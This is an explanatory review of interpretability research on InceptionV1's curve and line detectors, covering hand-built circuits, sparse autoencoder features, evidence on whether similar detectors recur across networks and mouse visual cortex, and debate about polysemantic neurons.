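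The test with angles is the most informative about lines, because an angle has two straight arms and no curve. The neuron responded whenever either arm lined up with the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve's shape. The response grew as the team rounded the corner step by step. So the neuron gets some of its excitation from straight segments at the right orientation, as one would expect if line detectors feed into it. This doesn't prove that line detectors are responsible, since early curve detectors may also respond to a straight segment along their tangent.

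### A copy with hand-written weights

The team also tried to build the curve detectors from scratch. Olah made the first version and Cammarata expanded it. According to Olah's slides, the copy has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program set all its weights without any training. The team then showed the same drawn curves to the copy and InceptionV1, and *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

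Writing down a circuit's weights is a demanding test of whether the researchers understood the mechanism, because a vague description isn't enough to do it. The result shows that an understandable algorithm can respond to drawn curves much as the original does. Photographs are harder because they contain textures, shadows and clutter, which the many small weights in the original might help it handle.

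The copy doesn't show how much InceptionV1's curve detectors rely on its line detectors, because two networks can respond similarly while weighting their inputs differently. To measure this reliance, researchers would have to remove the line inputs from the original network and see how much worse its curve detectors became. Olah described a similar edit to a different circuit, in which the team removed a neuron that detects right-facing animal heads and necks, and the network then misclassified right-facing animals.

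### Gaps between the curve detectors

The ten curve detectors are not evenly spaced around the full circle of orientations. Even spacing would put them 36° apart, but Cammarata's plot of their responses to curves at every orientation has two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom. These gaps are a problem for the claim that the detectors form a family covering all orientations. Anyone who groups neurons by rotation should be able to explain why some rotated copies are missing.

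The team answered that other neurons help fill the gaps. Mixed3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations. But the firing of such a neuron doesn't show which of its two curves is present, so later layers would need other neurons to tell them apart.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton looked for the missing orientations in combinations of neurons. Written out, a sparse autoencoder's sum of features is

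$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $x$ is the layer's activity at one position, $b$ is a constant, each direction $d_i$ is a fixed combination of neurons, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. A penalty during training keeps most of the features at zero. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch, where the curves are, and allowed eight times as many features as neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, chosen so that positions with strong activity appeared more often, and training ran through five billion examples in total.

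Gorton then repeated Cammarata's test with drawn curves. Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to orientations between theirs. The network therefore seems to represent curves at more orientations than its ten dedicated neurons cover, with the extra orientations spread across several neurons.

Gorton also examined neuron 359, a double curve detector. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features. Two of them each detected one of the two curves, while the third still detected both, which Gorton suspected was a failure of the method. In two more autoencoders with stronger penalties, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger as the penalty rose. This gives Gorton's suspicion some support, but changing the penalty can also affect what an autoencoder finds for reasons unrelated to how the network works.

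These results weaken the objection about gaps, but they also change the family's members from neurons to features. The original claim was about ten neurons, and the gaps are real for those neurons. Gorton presented the more complete set of features as a collection of examples in a very early report, without a systematic count. The report doesn't cover line detectors, so it doesn't show whether they have similar gaps or whether combinations of neurons fill them.

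## Whether other networks learn the same detectors

The catalogue describes one network, so its line detectors could be a quirk of that network's design and training. Olah's team suspected that they are not. *Zoom In* argues for universality by extension. Researchers widely accept that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, so if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be natural for the same ones to form there and to connect in the same ways. For this argument to work, four things have to be true:

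- First layers reliably learn Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors.
- The families in later layers also recur from one network to another.
- The recurring neurons detect the same feature, and not just features that tend to appear together in photographs.
- The weights between these features recur as well.

The evidence about first layers is strong. It becomes thinner further down the list, and very little of it concerns lines directly.

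### Gabor filters in other networks

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) reported that many networks trained on natural images learn first-layer features resembling Gabor filters and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset or task. Olah's team found that Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors make up most of the first layer in every vision network they had looked at. They also note that a fully connected network, which has no convolution to reuse filters across the image, learns Gabor filters over and over at different positions, orientations and scales.

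Compared with other networks, InceptionV1 has fairly messy first-layer filters. A later version, called TF-Slim, learned the same kinds of filter, but they are cleaner, probably because it uses batch normalization, a technique that rescales activity during training and helps early layers learn.

This matters for line detectors because they are built from Gabor filters. Other networks also have the pairs of opposite filters needed to build a complex Gabor. But having these filters doesn't guarantee that a network combines them into line detectors, and Yosinski and colleagues point out that features must become specific to the task by the last layer. Still, line detectors are only two layers above InceptionV1's Gabor filters, which makes it more plausible that they are general too.

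### Families in later layers

*Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also mentions a couple of low-level features found in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365, and in plain convolutional networks that the team trained from scratch on ImageNet. The essay calls this evidence anecdotal and leaves open whether such features are typical.

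Line detectors are not in that display. The main support for their universality is a general remark in the catalogue that the same neuron families seem to recur across models. *Curve Detectors* reports combing in curve detectors from many networks and also in line detectors, but doesn't specify whether any of those line detectors came from a network other than InceptionV1.

The team had planned a more careful comparison across models as the third of three articles on curves, after one on the neurons' behaviour and one on their circuits. Those two came out in 2020 and 2021, but the comparison is not among the nine articles the Circuits project published.

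### The same feature, or a correlated one

Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but *Zoom In* doesn't treat this as proof that the networks learned the same features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs despite being different features. Similarly, a neuron that detects thin lines in one network could be strongly correlated on photographs with a neuron that detects straight borders between objects in another.

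Correlation can also miss a real similarity. Suppose a neuron's response to a line at angle $\theta$ is $\cos 2(\theta-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is its preferred orientation, and ignore the ReLU. Since

$$\cos 2(\theta-\alpha) = \cos 2\alpha\,\cos 2\theta + \sin 2\alpha\,\sin 2\theta$$

two neurons that prefer 0° and 45° contain enough information to reconstruct a neuron with any other preferred orientation. A second network with neurons at 22.5° and 67.5° would have exactly the same information about lines. Yet no neuron in one network would match a neuron in the other with a correlation above about 0.71.

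*Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites 2015 work by Li and colleagues, who found that independently trained networks can learn individually similar features, and can also share information that they divide differently among their neurons. The 2026 paper concludes that early layers of one vision network tend to match early layers of another. This supports universality for whole layers, but it doesn't establish that any particular detector recurs in other networks.

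The most detailed comparison of a single family is in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. Schubert's team found individual neurons of this kind in four networks, at nearly the same relative depth:

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

In each network, the detectors together cover all 360° of orientation. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also contains some candidates, though the article lists only three orientations. The article describes tests with photographs and drawn patterns only for InceptionV1. For the other networks it relies on feature visualizations and weights, so the claim that their neurons detect the same thing is less well supported.

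### Whether the weights recur

Schubert's team also compared how the networks build these detectors. They approximated the weights from each earlier neuron $i$ to each high-low frequency detector $o$ by

$$W_{io}[u,v] \approx h_i\,H_o[u,v] + l_i\,L_o[u,v]$$

The nonnegative numbers $h_i$ and $l_i$ describe how strongly neuron $i$ belongs to each of two groups. The grids $H_o$ and $L_o$ show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. In InceptionV1, one group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture. Wherever one group excites the detector, the other inhibits it.

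The team found the same pattern in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. The team set the number of groups to two, so getting two each time is uninformative. But the groups were fine and coarse texture every time, with nearly opposite grids. InceptionV1's bottleneck might have made its groups unusually tidy, but the pattern also appears in networks without a bottleneck.

This is good evidence that a circuit can recur, but it covers only one step between layers. *Zoom In* had set a higher standard of finding matching features across several layers of several networks and showing that the same weights connect them. Besides InceptionV1, the article shows both the detectors and the weights only for AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, since it shows the detectors of InceptionV4 but the weights of InceptionV3.

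For lines, the circuit probably can't recur exactly. InceptionV1 has a layer of complex Gabors between its Gabor filters and its line detectors, whereas AlexNet's second layer takes its input directly from the first. AlexNet could still build a line detector there. Let $g_p$ be the total of a Gabor filter at position $p$ before the ReLU. An idealized complex Gabor adds the filter and its opposite, and the result is never negative, so a further ReLU changes nothing. The line detector is then

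$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_p w_p\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(g_p)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-g_p)\big]\Big)$$

which a single layer can compute by giving both filters in a pair the same weight. The feature would be the same but the circuit would be one layer shorter.

This also suggests a way to test what causes combing. If combing is a side effect of the shortcut that *Curve Detectors* proposes, it requires a layer of edge detectors between the Gabor filters and the line detectors. In that case, any line detectors in AlexNet's second layer should show no combing, because there is no such layer before them.

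### A network with built-in rotation

Olah and colleagues also tried to predict what an unusual network would learn. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet, but required half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. They did not tune it, and its test accuracy was very poor.

Even so, its version of mixed3b contained counterparts to many of InceptionV1's large families. These included curve detectors, boundary detectors, divot detectors and oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular direction. Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction of their approach. They argue that people who sort neurons by eye can easily fool themselves, but that it is hard to predict correctly by accident which features will form in a different architecture.

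The relevant evidence is that the network learned to copy curves and boundaries, since its design forced it to have rotated copies of whatever shapes it learned. The article doesn't report how many of the network's features had no counterpart in InceptionV1, or which predictions failed, so it is hard to tell how strong the match is. The network also learned from the same photographs as InceptionV1, so it is unclear how much the result depends on the data.

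Lines are not among the families named, but this is weak evidence that line detectors did not form, because the comparison was made at mixed3b, two layers after the line detectors in InceptionV1. The design is also wasteful for lines, since 16 rotated copies of a centred line detector would cover only eight orientations, each twice.

### Rotated copies in newer networks

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, set out to replace this kind of manual inspection with a measurement. They rotated an image, took one neuron's map of activity, and searched the layer for the neuron whose map of the original image, once rotated, matched it best. If $f(X)_c$ is neuron $c$'s map for image $X$ and $g$ is the rotation, the score is

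$$\max_{c'}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f(gX)_c,\; g\,f(X)_{c'}\big)$$

A high score means that when the image is rotated, either another neuron responds in the original neuron's place or the original neuron's response doesn't change. These two cases were measured separately.

They applied this to six trained networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°. Four were convolutional. The other two were a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other, and MLP-Mixer, which also works on patches. The early parts of all six networks had learned features with rotated copies, more so than the late parts. The two patch-based networks had less of this structure than the convolutional ones.

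Bruintjes and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten digit task. The first used upright digits. The other two used randomly rotated digits, and the network had to ignore the rotation in one and report it in the other. The early layers learned about the same amount of rotational structure in all three. Networks therefore seem to learn rotated copies of a detector even when the task doesn't reward them, although even upright digits contain strokes in many directions.

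These results make it more likely that other networks have families like InceptionV1's, but they don't identify the features in those families. Choosing the best match from a whole layer also favours layers with many neurons. The same measurements could serve as a rough test for line detectors. A line detector should match itself after a 180° rotation and a perpendicular line detector after 90°, whereas a curve detector matches a different detector each time. Edge detectors that respond the same way whichever side is dark would behave like line detectors in this test, so researchers would still have to draw long and short lines to tell the two apart.

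### Animal vision

*Zoom In* proposed an even more demanding test. If biologists found a feature in animals that researchers had first discovered in artificial networks, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to design 20 images that looked as different from each other as possible but should all excite the neuron strongly. They then showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the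 images produced about 75% of the response to each neuron's single best image, while the network had predicted 85%.

For many neurons, the designed images had two parts. One part could contain any piece of a particular texture, while the other had to contain a fixed pattern. Covering the texture reduced the real neurons' response to 33%, and covering the fixed pattern reduced it to 74%. Among 1,200 neurons, 76.5% preferred finer detail in the texture part. Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors and may help both kinds of visual system find boundaries.

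InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors loosely resemble the mouse neurons. They make up 15 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a (about 6%), far below the share in mice. They also respond to fine and coarse texture in general, while the mouse neurons need a particular texture on one side and a particular pattern on the other. The evidence for the preference for finer detail comes from the designed images, and a further test of boundaries between different gratings used only the predictive model. That model is a convolutional network, so it might have introduced some of the resemblance. Ding and colleagues got similar images from a different model design, which makes this less likely.

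The best-established biological parallel is to complex Gabors, which come one step before line detectors. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel described complex cells, which, much like complex Gabors, respond to stripes at one orientation wherever the stripes fall. Ding and colleagues found that a small subset of their mouse neurons behaved this way, but they did not test whether any preferred one long line over a Gabor pattern, the property that defines a line detector. *Curve Detectors* mentions weak evidence of combing in a macaque, where one of the images that most excited a neuron in visual area V4 was a circle with lines sticking out of it.

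In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the broader claim that networks trained on large and diverse datasets converge on the same representations. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes the idea as influential but somewhat controversial. Even if it is right, different networks need not have matching neurons. The hypothesis concerns the overall geometry of a layer's activity, and the example with the cosines shows that two networks could have exactly the same geometry even if their neurons don't match.

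### Whether neurons are the right thing to compare

Polysemantic neurons make it even harder to tell whether two networks have learned the same detector. Two networks might share a line feature but mix it with different features, so that no pair of neurons matches. Two neurons might also look identical in their feature visualizations but respond differently to other images. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that separating mixed features reveals hidden similarities between representations.

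Researchers could instead compare features from sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find curve orientations that no single neuron covered. But Gorton's features changed with the training penalty, so a mismatch between two networks' features could come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

In a 2026 essay, Cammarata challenges the idea that neurons needed separating. *Zoom In* had based its space-saving explanation on a circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cammarata argues that no later neuron reads that combination back out, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He also retrained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones learned coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

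Cammarata has also reinterpreted a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which had become a standard example of a neuron that detects unrelated features. *Zoom In* stated that the neuron was not detecting anything the two had in common. According to a 2026 news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, he now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, formed by two straight lines meeting at an angle.

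Among the critics quoted in the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Much of the argument is about language models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. This measures how many neurons a model needs at once, not whether each neuron has a single job.

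Cammarata describes his improved network as broadly legible throughout, which would include its early layers, but the vision results he emphasizes come from later ones. Those results still matter for universality because changes to the architecture alone made the last layer interpretable, so two networks trained on the same photographs can have very different neurons. TF-Slim has cleaner versions of the same first-layer filters, so in that layer architecture seems to affect how well features form more than which ones form. Line detectors are close enough to the first layer that the same may be true of them.

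Cammarata's results on size suggest that other networks might have a different number of line detectors even if they learn the same family. A smaller network could cover all orientations with a few broadly tuned neurons, while a larger one could use many narrowly tuned ones. A fair comparison would therefore test whether each network has neurons that respond more strongly to a long line than to a Gabor pattern and together cover 180°, without requiring them to make up 25% of a layer. His retrained networks would be a good place to start, because they vary in size but share the same training data.
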